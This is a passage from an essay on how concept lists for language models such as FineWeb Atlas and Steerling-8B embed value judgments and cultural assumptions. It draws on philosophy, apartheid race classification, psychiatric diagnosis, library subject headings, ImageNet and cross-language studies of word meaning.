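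Thick concepts tend to make sense only within a particular outlook. People who reject the sexual morality behind "lewd" usually avoid the word. FineWeb Atlas has a milder example, "Abundance mindset", which it describes as a belief that there is enough success to go around, "fostering a positive outlook and collaborative behavior". Someone who thinks the belief is naive could identify the same passages but would describe them differently.

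When a definition contains a value judgment, so does the research that uses it. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgment. "Commuting reduces well-being" is a mixed claim because a researcher has to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or functioning well. In *Value-Added Science*, an essay for the LSE, Alexandrova distinguishes this from inductive risk. Better evidence can reduce the chance of error, but it can't settle what well-being should mean.

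Anyone who used FineWeb Atlas to study abuse would face this problem. Its description of "Abuse in relationships" specifies "a focus on bodily harm". Suppose a researcher used the labels to find out whether people discuss abuse more often in online forums than in newspapers. If forum users write mainly about controlling behaviour and newspapers report mainly on assaults, the answer could depend on that phrase. The researcher could calculate everything correctly and still reach a conclusion that someone with a broader idea of abuse would reject. Alexandrova wants principles for using such claims properly. She doesn't want scientists to abandon them, which would mean giving up the study of health and well-being.

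In "Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?" (2000), Sally Haslanger distinguished how people use a concept from what they want it for. Her approach, now known as *ameliorative analysis*, is to look for the definition that best serves a legitimate purpose, even if it departs from ordinary usage. Her purpose was to fight injustice, so she defined women partly by their subordinate social position. By this definition, a world without that subordination would have no women, though it would still have females. Haslanger accepted this, but many readers have taken it as a reason to reject the definition.

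Her question is useful even to people who dislike her answer. A charity that helps victims needs a concept of abuse that includes coercive control, while a hospital that wants to predict injuries may do better with one limited to bodily harm. A general-purpose list like FineWeb Atlas has no single purpose to check its definitions against, so builders who defend a definition by saying that it works would also have to say for whom it works.

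### Can careful definition take the values out?

Philosophers disagree about whether description and evaluation can be separated. Many think they can, which would let a list builder define each concept in factual terms and leave users to decide whether the thing is good or bad. The dispute goes back at least to 1958, when Philippa Foot argued that some facts already imply an evaluation. She thought that if a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, nobody could consistently deny that it was rude.

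One reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, is to apply the same reasoning to "lewd". If an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and whatever is lewd is bad in some way, then anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display must think it bad in some way. But people can plainly accept the description without condemning the dance, which suggests that the description and the condemnation are separate.

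The best-known argument on the other side comes from John McDowell. If someone could isolate the factual part of a thick concept, an outsider who knew only that part could predict exactly when insiders would use the word. McDowell doubted that an outsider could do this. Someone with no feeling for why a community admires a virtue might learn examples of it and still misjudge new ones.

Defenders of separating description from evaluation have an answer, but it doesn't help list builders much. Stephan Burton proposed in 1992 that a thick term means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance" of a described feature. For "selfish", the feature is putting oneself first, and the context determines which instances count. This keeps the description apart from the evaluation, but only because the description no longer settles every case. On Burton's account, then, an annotator can't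 tell from the written description alone whether the instance in a passage counts.

It is hard to define "toxic" online comments without making value judgments. A builder might define a toxic comment as one that contains a threat, a slur or an insult aimed at a person. That would probably make annotators more consistent, but "insult" is itself a thick concept. Replacing it with a list of forbidden words would make the definition factual, but it would also catch friends joking with each other and miss cruelty in polite language. To correct the list, the builder would need some idea of what makes a comment toxic. The builder could keep the values out by leaving the list alone and renaming the concept "contains a listed word", but that would mean giving up the name that made people want the concept.

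A toxicity classifier depends on value judgments because it learns from people who were judging the comments, and it would have learned something else from annotators who judged differently. It might still seem to succeed where McDowell's outsider was supposed to fail, since it can learn to predict which new comments people will call toxic without disapproving of anything. If it predicts them well, that is some evidence that toxic comments share features that nobody has managed to write down.

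"Acceleration" is a much easier case for the separatists. FineWeb Atlas defines it as the rate of change of velocity over time and puts it in class Q, science. People can apply this definition accurately whatever they think of fast cars, and nobody's reputation depends on whether a passage counts. Rudner cites Rudolf Carnap's distinction between the practical question of which kinds of things a language should recognise and questions asked within the language, which can have factual answers. Including acceleration on a list is a practical choice, though hardly a controversial one, and the definition then almost entirely determines which passages count.

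The threshold can still matter if something important depends on it. A car's airbag system measures sudden changes in speed and opens the airbag if they indicate a crash. Someone can die if the airbag fails to open, and the driver can be injured if it opens on a bumpy road. The engineers who set the threshold have to weigh those harms, even though they all agree on what acceleration is.

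## What have earlier classification systems done to the people they sort?

Governments, hospitals and libraries were sorting people long before anyone built a concept model. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) imagine two clerks entering cases into the same database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out of the medical records, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and includes it. Someone later adds up the entries to show a court how common abortion is, and can't tell that the clerks followed different rules. The example would also suit the abortion entries in FineWeb Atlas.

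### Categories that nobody notices

Bowker and Star treat classifications as infrastructure, which people depend on all day and rarely look at unless something breaks. A decision about categories may be political when somebody makes it, but other people often see it as a technical detail. They build forms, databases and working habits on top of it, which makes it harder to notice and harder to change. Bowker and Star think that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable, and describe it as "not bad, but dangerous". They also think that classifications get less scrutiny because they are boring to study.

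Most large classifications have a catch-all category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories* (her term for catch-alls), looks at the standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 such categories. An occupation goes into a catch-all if too few people do it to matter statistically. Star points out that this rule would put the prime minister under "not elsewhere classified". A health agency with a similar rule would put a case of bubonic plague in a catch-all too.

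A catch-all can therefore mix trivial cases with the first signs of something new. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that doctors associated with elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger men in San Francisco. Many of them were gay, and one early name for the underlying illness, now called AIDS, was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who had caught it from blood transfusions or through healthcare work didn't fit the name, and their cases remained puzzling for several years. Most health officials also took years to acknowledge that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends. Because the name fitted most of the known patients, it probably made the others easier to overlook, though Star also blames stigma and a lack of research money for the slow response.

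### Race classification under apartheid

In 1950, South Africa's government passed a law assigning everyone to a racial group. The main groups were Europeans, Asians, "coloured" people (people of mixed race) and black Africans, whom the government called "natives" or "Bantu". A person's group determined where they could live, work and go to school.

Apartheid law needed what Bowker and Star call Aristotelian categories, in which a definition settles every case. Nobody could define race scientifically, so officials used prototypes, judging how closely a person resembled a typical member of each group. The boards that heard disputed cases considered appearance first and, if that was unclear, "general acceptance", meaning the group other people thought the person belonged to. Officials studied cheekbones and felt earlobes. In the "pencil test", they put a pencil in a person's hair to see whether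 it stayed.

Because the authorities had both kinds of category, they could use one whenever the other produced an answer they disliked. David Wong, a Durban man born in China to Chinese parents, received a white identity card after his neighbours swore that they accepted him as white. The government responded by amending the law so that a person's claimed descent would decide such cases.

About 100,000 people applied to change groups, and few succeeded. In 1968, officials moved 227 people to a more privileged group, all at their own request, and 38 to a less privileged group, only four of whom had asked to move. An appeal took 14 months on average. During that time, a white school wouldn't admit a child classified as coloured, and attending a coloured school could count as evidence that the classification was right.

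Sandra Laing was ten when her white school expelled her in 1966 because of her dark skin. Her parents were white, but officials reclassified her as coloured, which meant she could legally stay in her own home only if she was registered as a servant. For much of the next two years, she put on her school uniform every morning and waited in the house. Her parents' appeals eventually got her reclassified as white, but other white parents still didn't want her in their children's schools. As an adult, she lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so they could live together legally.

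Bowker and Star call this *torque*, the twisting of a life by a classification that doesn't match it. Laing's appearance, her parents and later her partner pointed to different groups, and the law allowed her only one. Apartheid is an extreme case, as they acknowledge, and harm on this scale required police and prisons as well as categories. But the rule that each person belong to a single group caused some of the harm itself, because somebody then had to decide where to put people who had been living between groups.

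### People who change in response

A coloured school that helps to make its pupils coloured is a crude example of what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the *looping effect*. His London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* describes the kinds of people that scientists study as "moving targets", because investigating and classifying people changes them. The classification then no longer describes quite the same people. Pluto, by contrast, did not change when astronomers stopped calling it a planet in 2006.

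One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. *Severals* (Hacking, 1992) describes scattered cases in the nineteenth century and then, from about 1972, what one psychiatrist called an epidemic in North America. His explanation is roughly that once the diagnosis was well known, troubled people and their therapists had a pattern to follow, and more patients came to fit it. The rise in diagnoses can't prove this, because doctors may also have begun to notice cases they used to miss.

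People in a category can also change it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952 and as a "sexual deviation" in 1968. From 1970, gay activists protested at the association's annual meetings, once disrupting a talk about aversion therapy. *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*, which compares the psychiatrists' decision with the astronomers', says the protests started three years of debate in journals and committees. On 15 December 1973, the association's board voted to remove homosexuality from the list of disorders. After psychoanalysts objected, the association put the decision to its members. *The weight of harm* records that 58 percent of the 10,000 who voted supported it.

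Historians give different weight to the reasons behind the vote to remove homosexuality from the DSM. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, emphasises a comparison between theories that treated homosexuality as an illness and those that treated it as normal. The review *Sexual orientation and gender identity* calls activism the most important catalyst. These accounts are compatible, because the protesters made psychiatrists reopen the question, and the psychiatrists then had to say what a mental disorder is. Their terminology committee decided that disorders regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does neither. That test still involves a judgment about what counts as functioning well, but psychiatrists could apply it to other diagnoses and argue about it openly. A diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality remained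 until 1987.

### Subject headings and the people who change them

A subject heading is a standard phrase that librarians attach to books on the same topic. According to the blog Everybody's Libraries, most American libraries use the Library of Congress's headings, partly because few can afford to maintain their own and partly because shared headings let them exchange records.

In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), the cataloguer Sanford Berman reviewed the Library of Congress's subject headings about people. He argued that headings such as "Yellow peril" and "Jewish question" suited only a white, Christian, middle-class reader, and he proposed replacements. Hope Olson argued more generally in *The Power to Name* (2002) that cataloguers' long-standing aim of serving "the public" with one universal language makes the majority's point of view the default. For example, a catalogue that lists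 "Women astronauts" beside "Astronauts" treats men as the normal case, even though neither heading is offensive.

The best-documented dispute is about the Library of Congress subject heading "Illegal aliens", which dates from 1980. The Library refused a request to drop it in 2014, but students from Dartmouth College kept petitioning with the help of library associations (Public Libraries Online, 2016). In 2016, the Library agreed to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead. It said it wanted to name the act of living somewhere without authorisation and avoid describing the people as illegal (quoted in The Washington Times, 2016).

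Republicans in Congress objected. In April 2016, a House subcommittee told the Library to keep certain headings that match the wording of federal immigration law, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. The full committee narrowly supported the instruction, and the old heading stayed for another five years. Some universities, including Harvard, stopped using it in the meantime.

In November 2021, the Library of Congress finally replaced the subject heading "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision. According to Wikipedia's article on the heading, two Republican senators called the change "Orwellian", while some librarians thought the new wording was still dehumanising.

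The Library has made other changes much faster. In early 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the name "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico and "Mount McKinley" for Denali. The Library proposed 45 matching revisions and gave cataloguers less than a day to comment instead of the usual three weeks, according to the librarian Violet Fox. In a letter reproduced by the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, a committee of the American Library Association objected that the changes rested on "political concerns".

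In August 2026, another presidential order renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America". *Library of Congress: "POTUS pawns"* (Fox, 2026) recounts that the Library scheduled the new heading on 3 September, allowed no comments and approved it on 11 September. Berman, at 92, had typed a letter asking the Library not to make the change. The Library cited a 1947 law on standardising geographic names, and it normally follows the federal board that sets them. Fox replies that it makes exceptions, such as using "Great Britain" where the board uses "United Kingdom". Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026) reported that Canada's national library then created its own heading with the old name.

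The students waited about seven years for their change, compared with about two weeks for the president. Fox doesn't know whether the Library received instructions about the 2025 headings or acted because it expected them. Either way, the usual comment period gave little protection once the Library was willing to shorten or skip it.

Software may make established headings harder to change. Staff at the Library of Congress have turned about 20.3 million catalogue records into embeddings, according to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026). An experimental tool uses them to find records similar to a new book's and suggests reusing or modifying their headings. The Library says this avoids the invented headings a chatbot might produce, because the suggestions come from real records. For the same reason, the tool is likely to repeat earlier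 cataloguers' choices.

### ImageNet's person categories

AI researchers had a similar experience with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English synonym sets that Princeton researchers began in the 1980s. ImageNet inherited thousands of entries under "person". The builders gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to check them.

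Words like "loser" and "kleptomaniac" belong in a database of English because people use them, but as labels on photographs of real people they are accusations that the picture can't support. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen made this criticism in *Excavating AI* (2019). They also put a model trained on the person categories online, so people could upload photographs of themselves and see how it labeled them.

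*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang et al., 2019) audited the 2,832 person categories in ImageNet. It judged 1,593 unsafe because the words were offensive in themselves or could offend in some contexts. Another 1,081 were safe but too hard to identify by sight. A photograph rarely shows that someone is a philanthropist, for instance. That left 158 categories, or about 6 percent.

Most researchers had been using a smaller version of ImageNet, which limited the harm because only three of its 1,000 categories were kinds of people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver. But the other person categories had been in the full collection for about ten years, and most of the safe ones failed because they were bad categories for sorting pictures, even though they were reasonable words for describing people.

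### Why groups still need names

Removing every category for people would cause problems of its own. Bowker and Star describe how, after doctors stopped diagnosing hysteria, people who would once have had that diagnosis were spread across many other diagnoses and no longer had a reason to see the same doctors or learn from one another. Star gives a related example of a teenager with Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979, who might have thought he was the only one. A person who knows that millions of others share a condition can join a movement, as AIDS patients and their supporters later did to press for research.

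Measuring unfair treatment also requires named categories. After removing most of ImageNet's person categories, Yang and colleagues analysed the gender, skin colour and age of the people pictured in those that remained. They needed categories for those traits to recommend ways to balance the pictures. Some critical race theorists defend *strategic essentialism*, the use of a racial category despite doubts about its scientific basis, because racism is real and the category helps people obtain resources and justice. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reported a proposal to drop race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 US census, which raises the same concern about measuring unfair treatment.

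Leaving a group unnamed doesn't reliably protect it. In the 1980s, American insurers weren't allowed to discriminate by sexual preference. According to Star, they could still guess who was gay from demographics and location, so a single man aged between 18 and 40 who lived in San Francisco's Castro district might be unable to get health insurance.

These are good reasons to keep some categories for groups of people, especially for detecting discrimination. But they don't show that any particular name or boundary is right, and a category justified for one purpose may be harmful for another. For example, a hospital and an insurer could want the same information about a patient for opposite reasons.

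### What carries over to a model's vocabulary

Bowker and Star suggest asking how tightly a category attaches to a person, how much of the person's life it covers, who controls it and whether anyone can reverse it. By these measures, a concept in a language model is usually much milder than a racial group under apartheid. Steerling-8B's concepts attach to text, and many can be active at once, so the model doesn't have to assign anyone to a single group. The Female label on "Alice likes ice cream" in its training data doesn't affect where Alice can live. How mild the concepts are, though, depends on how people use the model's concept scores. An employer who ran job applicants' messages through the model and stored the results would be attaching the concepts to people.

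Looping is probably weaker too. People can respond to a classification if they know about it or if others treat them differently because of it, but most people whose writing is in a training corpus will never learn how it was labeled. This could change if concept scores began to affect who gets a job or a loan.

The mixture of definitions and prototypes is a closer match. A semantic card gives a definition, but the model learned from labelled examples, so an auditor who reads only the cards could approve a definition that the model doesn't follow.

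Renaming a concept also differs from changing what it covers. When the Library of Congress replaced "Illegal aliens", the new headings still led readers to the books that had carried the old one. A developer could reword a concept's label just as easily, and the model would go on detecting the same passages. To change what the concept covers, the developer would have to relabel text and train the model on it. The psychiatrists' decision in 1973 changed what a concept covered, since it altered who counted as ill.

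Library catalogues keep a record of earlier names, a safeguard that a semantic card lacks. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) keeps "Lake Ontario" as a cross-reference to the new heading, along with more than a dozen other names such as "Skanadario", and records when the heading changed. A reader who searches for the old name can still find the books and see that the heading was changed. A semantic card also has no record of the concepts that a merge combined.

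ImageNet is the closest precedent for how a concept list might spread. Its builders used WordNet because it already existed and covered a great deal, and libraries use the Library of Congress's headings for much the same reason. FineWeb Atlas is free to download, while labelling billions of tokens from scratch is expensive. If other developers train models on the Atlas's labels, its definition of "Abuse in relationships", which focuses on bodily harm, could end up in models whose builders never discussed what should count as abuse.

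## Whose culture does a concept list reflect?

One of the concepts in FineWeb Atlas is "401(k) plans", a retirement account that employers in the United States offer their staff. The label applies to 15,538 passages. Most American readers would find it unremarkable, but a reader in Japan or Kenya might have to look it up. Guide Labs wants its concepts to be human-understandable, and anyone can understand this one from its description. But people can understand a category without using it, so a list of understandable concepts may still reflect how one group of people divides up the world. How much this matters depends on how far people share concepts.

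### Comparing words across languages

Languages sometimes use one word for two ideas, which linguists call *colexification*. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of the English "funny", which can mean humorous or odd, and the Russian "ruka", which covers the hand and the arm. If many languages use one word for the same two ideas, people probably see those ideas as related.

Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used colexification to map emotion words in 2,474 languages. Every language family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how strongly they arouse the body. The maps otherwise varied a lot, though less between language families from neighbouring regions. For example, *Beyond English* reports that "anger" is close to "rage" in English, but its equivalents are closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian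 languages of the Caucasus and to pride in the Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Tagalog.

Colexification is a rough guide to what people think, since English speakers can tell a good joke from a strange smell even though they might call both "funny". In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) looked instead at how people use words for 1,010 mostly everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia, so words that appeared in similar contexts had similar embeddings.

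For instance, to compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", their method finds the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English and checks how close their French translations are to "beau". "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" have similarities to "beautiful" of 0.51 to 0.55, but their translations have similarities to "beau" of only 0.20 to 0.32. The alignment score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

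| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, time and relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |

When English is compared with itself, using two different collections of text, the average score is only 0.53, so "dog" aligns better than its score might suggest. Words for numbers, time and relatives probably align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. "Five" is related to "ten" in much the same way in any language that counts in tens. Feathers are much the same everywhere, but people evidently write about them in different contexts.

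Thompson and colleagues found no significant link between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages, but *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compared 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. Both studies found that meanings differ more between more distant cultures. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity using 92 traits unrelated to language, and it still predicted alignment after they accounted for geography and the history of the languages, so the mismatches aren't only noise.

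The scores are only a rough guide to which parts of a concept list are likely to suit speakers of other languages. They partly reflect which subjects people write about, and they matched bilingual people's judgments only moderately, with a correlation of 0.33 for 201 pairs of Dutch and English words. The sample also leans towards the languages of northern Eurasia. Languages tend to borrow technical terms such as "methylation" from one another, so the many scientific concepts on Steerling-8B's list should carry over well. Food concepts may carry over less well, since alignment was most strongly linked to cultural similarity for words about food and drink.

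### Speakers of the same language

People who speak the same language can also understand its words differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

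The researchers then grouped people whose answers followed similar patterns, using a statistical method that favours fewer groups unless the data support more. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people had a 14 to 70 percent chance of belonging to the same group for animals, and a 13 to 33 percent chance for politicians. People were mostly unaware of these differences. On all but the least controversial questions, they expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, regardless of how many did.

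Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds, which is most of what labeling a concept requires. Such disagreement doesn't show that Americans have a dozen different ideas of a finch. A second experiment, more relevant to concept lists, asked 1,000 people whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful.

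FineWeb Atlas has 587 concepts for tone, many of which involve this sort of judgment. "Neutral" applies to 34.5 percent of passages and "factual" to 51.5 percent. People who disagree about politics may well disagree about which passages are neutral. Marti and colleagues' results suggest that whoever checks the labels will overestimate how many others would make the same choice.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

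Even if people's concepts differ, a language model trained on many languages might develop a set of concepts that belongs to none of those languages. Researchers have looked for such a set inside models and found evidence both for and against it.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers before the model turned them into French. Small grammatical words such as "le" and "du" did not appear in English first.

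Schut and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and found that the share of words that passed through English varied by model. When the models wrote in Mandarin, it ranged from 41 percent for Aya-23, trained on 23 languages, to 71 percent for Gemma 2, which the researchers list as trained on English alone. They also tried steering the models towards topics such as animals. Steering worked best when they derived the adjustment from English sentences, even if the model was writing in another language.

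Other studies found more sharing between languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) used the same technique on BLOOM, an older multilingual model, and found a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in its middle and upper layers. The mixture was similar regardless of the question's language. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), researchers copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and could change the language of the answer without changing the concept, or vice versa.

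These findings can be reconciled, because a model shaped mostly by English could still use one set of concepts for all languages. Schut and colleagues themselves found some sharing. When they blended the hidden states for an English and a Dutch question about Canada's capital, the model still usually answered correctly. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English, since it has to express every hidden state as a word from the model's vocabulary, a problem that *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines. The amount of sharing probably also depends on the concept. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) cites one earlier study that found a single direction for refusing requests in every language tested, and another that found only weak sharing of features linked to negation.

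The clearest evidence that training languages affect concepts comes from a controlled experiment in *Double Trouble* (2026). It compared models trained only on English with models trained on the same amount of English plus a second language. The researchers aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as one from red to white. Brides wear white in some countries and red in others, so a model's concept of a wedding dress might depend on its training languages. In 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts by more than the usual difference between two English-only models. The word on a semantic card could therefore stay the same while the concept it refers to changed with the training data.

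Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that one of the model's discovered concepts covers "you" in six languages. Nobody trained the model to connect those words. But French and German speakers have to choose between a familiar and a polite "you", and a single concept for both wouldn't show which they had chosen. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that some concepts, including honorifics (forms that show respect), can't be matched across languages without losing information.

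### Whose values, and what can exist

So far the comparison has been between concepts that people already have words for. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) focus more on possibilities that a system never presents. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a picture of a tree. They also tried telling it that the user was from Iran, and making the request in Persian. The style changed, but the model kept drawing a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots.

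Someone concerned with values might ask whether the pictures show Iranian landscapes fairly or leave out Iranian styles of art. Haghighi and colleagues also ask what the system takes a tree to be. A tree can be an individual plant that ends at the ground, or part of a network that exchanges water and nutrients through roots and fungi. Some people also think trees have a spirit. A collection of pictures could include every country's trees and still treat all of them as separate objects.

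They use *ontological harm* to mean the long-term damage done by systems that "constrain or foreclose ways of being in the world". For example, a therapy chatbot might treat users of every background respectfully but always assume that people heal alone, and never suggest healing as a community.

The idea applies directly to concept lists. Because "Abundance mindset" is listed, people can argue about whether its description is fair. If a list has no concept for communal healing, users can't turn it up, and they may not notice that it is missing.

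The harm is harder to establish. Haghighi and colleagues don't measure any effect on users, and someone who sees a picture of a tree without roots still knows that trees have roots. Any set of categories leaves something out, so the definition needs a way to tell a harmful omission from an ordinary one. The line between values and ontology isn't very sharp either, since leaving out the roots could also reflect a judgment about what is worth showing.

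Haghighi and colleagues' evidence about chatbots is suggestive at best. They put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, the chatbots started with a biological individual, and Bard described people as interconnected beings only when told to consider non-Western ideas. The chatbots named Western schools of thought separately but often grouped others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies". The researchers asked each question only once, so the answers can't show how consistently a chatbot responds, and these systems are several generations old. They describe the exercise as a way to raise questions, not as a systematic audit.

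### How a culture gets into the list

Culture most obviously enters a concept list through the corpus. FineWeb Atlas is designed for English text, and according to its documentation, labels on passages in other languages may be unreliable. In describing the list's range, Monson mentions Stockholm, NASCAR, an American motor-racing organisation, and Fort Wayne, a city in Indiana. American retirement accounts probably have their own entry because English-language websites discuss them so often.

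A corpus can also bias a concept that sounds universal. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* analysed a collection of 630 billion words and found that people use "person" more like "man" than like "woman". Monson reports that "Christianity" and "Religion" occur together in about 2.2 million passages in FineWeb Atlas, or 2.3 percent of the total. If other faiths appear much less often, a model trained on these labels would learn what religion is mainly from Christian examples, even if the concept's description favoured no faith. Guide Labs has published how often every pair of concepts occurs together, so anyone can check how often other faiths appear with "Religion".

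According to Monson and colleagues, the tagging model gave the passage about Inanna and her suitors the tag "mythology". Few people would object, since the religion of ancient Mesopotamia died out long ago. But a tagger also has to label stories about Krishna or Moses as mythology, religion or history, and readers of different faiths would choose different labels.

The arrangement of the concepts also reflects a national point of view. The Library of Congress Classification gives the history of the United States its own top-level class, E, which makes sense for a library that serves the US Congress. FineWeb Atlas has 314 concepts in that class, 496 in the class for world history and 108 in another for the Americas, so the United States has about a third of the concepts in the three main history classes. Someone checking the list for gaps would see a well-filled class for American history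 and no equivalent class for India or Nigeria.

### Would a broader corpus fix it?

Haghighi and colleagues doubt that collecting text from more places and in more languages would be enough to solve this problem, because they found that diverse ideas in the training data can stay "relatively hidden". The chatbots had presumably learned about other views of what a human is, since they could describe them, but they did so only when asked.

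A concept list might benefit more from new text than a chatbot does, because Atlas counts each unique tag once, however rare it is, while a chatbot tends to give the most common answer. For example, rotating savings clubs, whose members pay into a shared fund and take turns receiving it, are common in parts of Africa and Asia. If Guide Labs added articles about them, the list might well gain a new concept.

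The concept list could also omit the savings clubs even though the corpus describes them. The tagger might label the articles "personal finance". If it used the clubs' local names instead, the embedding model might not place those names close together, and the coherence filter could drop the cluster. A later merge could also combine the clubs with ordinary savings accounts.

More text also wouldn't change which properties the tagger records. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents models that annotate documents in 57 languages, which greatly improves coverage, but they describe every document using the same 18 properties. Haghighi and colleagues found a similar limit in Generative Agents, a simulation of 25 characters run by a language model. The program stores each character's experiences as memories and scores their importance, so a breakup normally scores higher than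 breakfast. But it records only what happens while the characters are awake. Adding text about cultures that take dreams seriously wouldn't give the characters dreams to remember, because the program has no way to store them.

Translating an English list would take less work than building new ones, but a category adapted from English may not exist in the other language or may work differently there. *Beyond English* gives this warning about the word lists that psychologists use to analyse text.

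Another approach is to ask people from each culture what matters to them. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to study how culture affects values. The communities disagreed about which situations reveal their values, so a single set of questions would have suited some better than others. Leaving out parts of a community also changed the results, so a few representatives may not be enough.

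Even in this study, participants started with a preselected set of questions. To save them work, the researchers collected questions from existing datasets and had GPT-5.2 remove those that seemed unrealistic or unlikely to reveal cultural differences. Participants could reject any remaining question and choose another, but they couldn't bring back one the model had removed.

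## Is there a correct set of concepts to discover?

Nobody would need to choose a model's concepts if there were one correct set to discover. A developer could check a list of concepts the way a chemist checks a list of elements, and any objection to an entry would be either right or wrong.

### Categories that nature supplies

Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it groups things by how they are, regardless of what people want from them. Gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why gold doesn't tarnish and why it melts at the temperature it does. Someone who measures the melting point of one pure sample therefore knows the melting point of the next. Some prospectors mistook pyrite for gold because the two look alike, and they would have been wrong whatever their purposes.

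Discovery can also settle which categories to merge. Doctors once had separate names for a wasting disease of the lungs (consumption), swollen glands in the neck (scrofula) and a collapse of the spine (Pott's disease). After Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, most cases of all three turned out to be the same infection. That shared cause was a much better reason to merge them than a similarity threshold.

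John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a similar hope for concepts in general. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that very different learners, human or artificial, will settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a formal result that supports part of it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what the observations have in common with a hidden variable, but they may not use the same one. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out hers, Λ, whatever Bob's happens to be. She has that guarantee if Λ meets two conditions:

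P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)  (redundancy)

Here P( · | Λ) is a probability given Λ, and f₁ and f₂ are any functions. Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ from either observation alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, Alice can measure either of two well-separated chunks and get the temperature of both. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of those in the other. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but his variable also has to account for everything the chunks have in common. That includes temperature, so his variable must contain it.

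Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's variable can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

A category can have a fuzzy edge and still translate well. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch was mostly heads or mostly tails. The batches nearly always agree, except when the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

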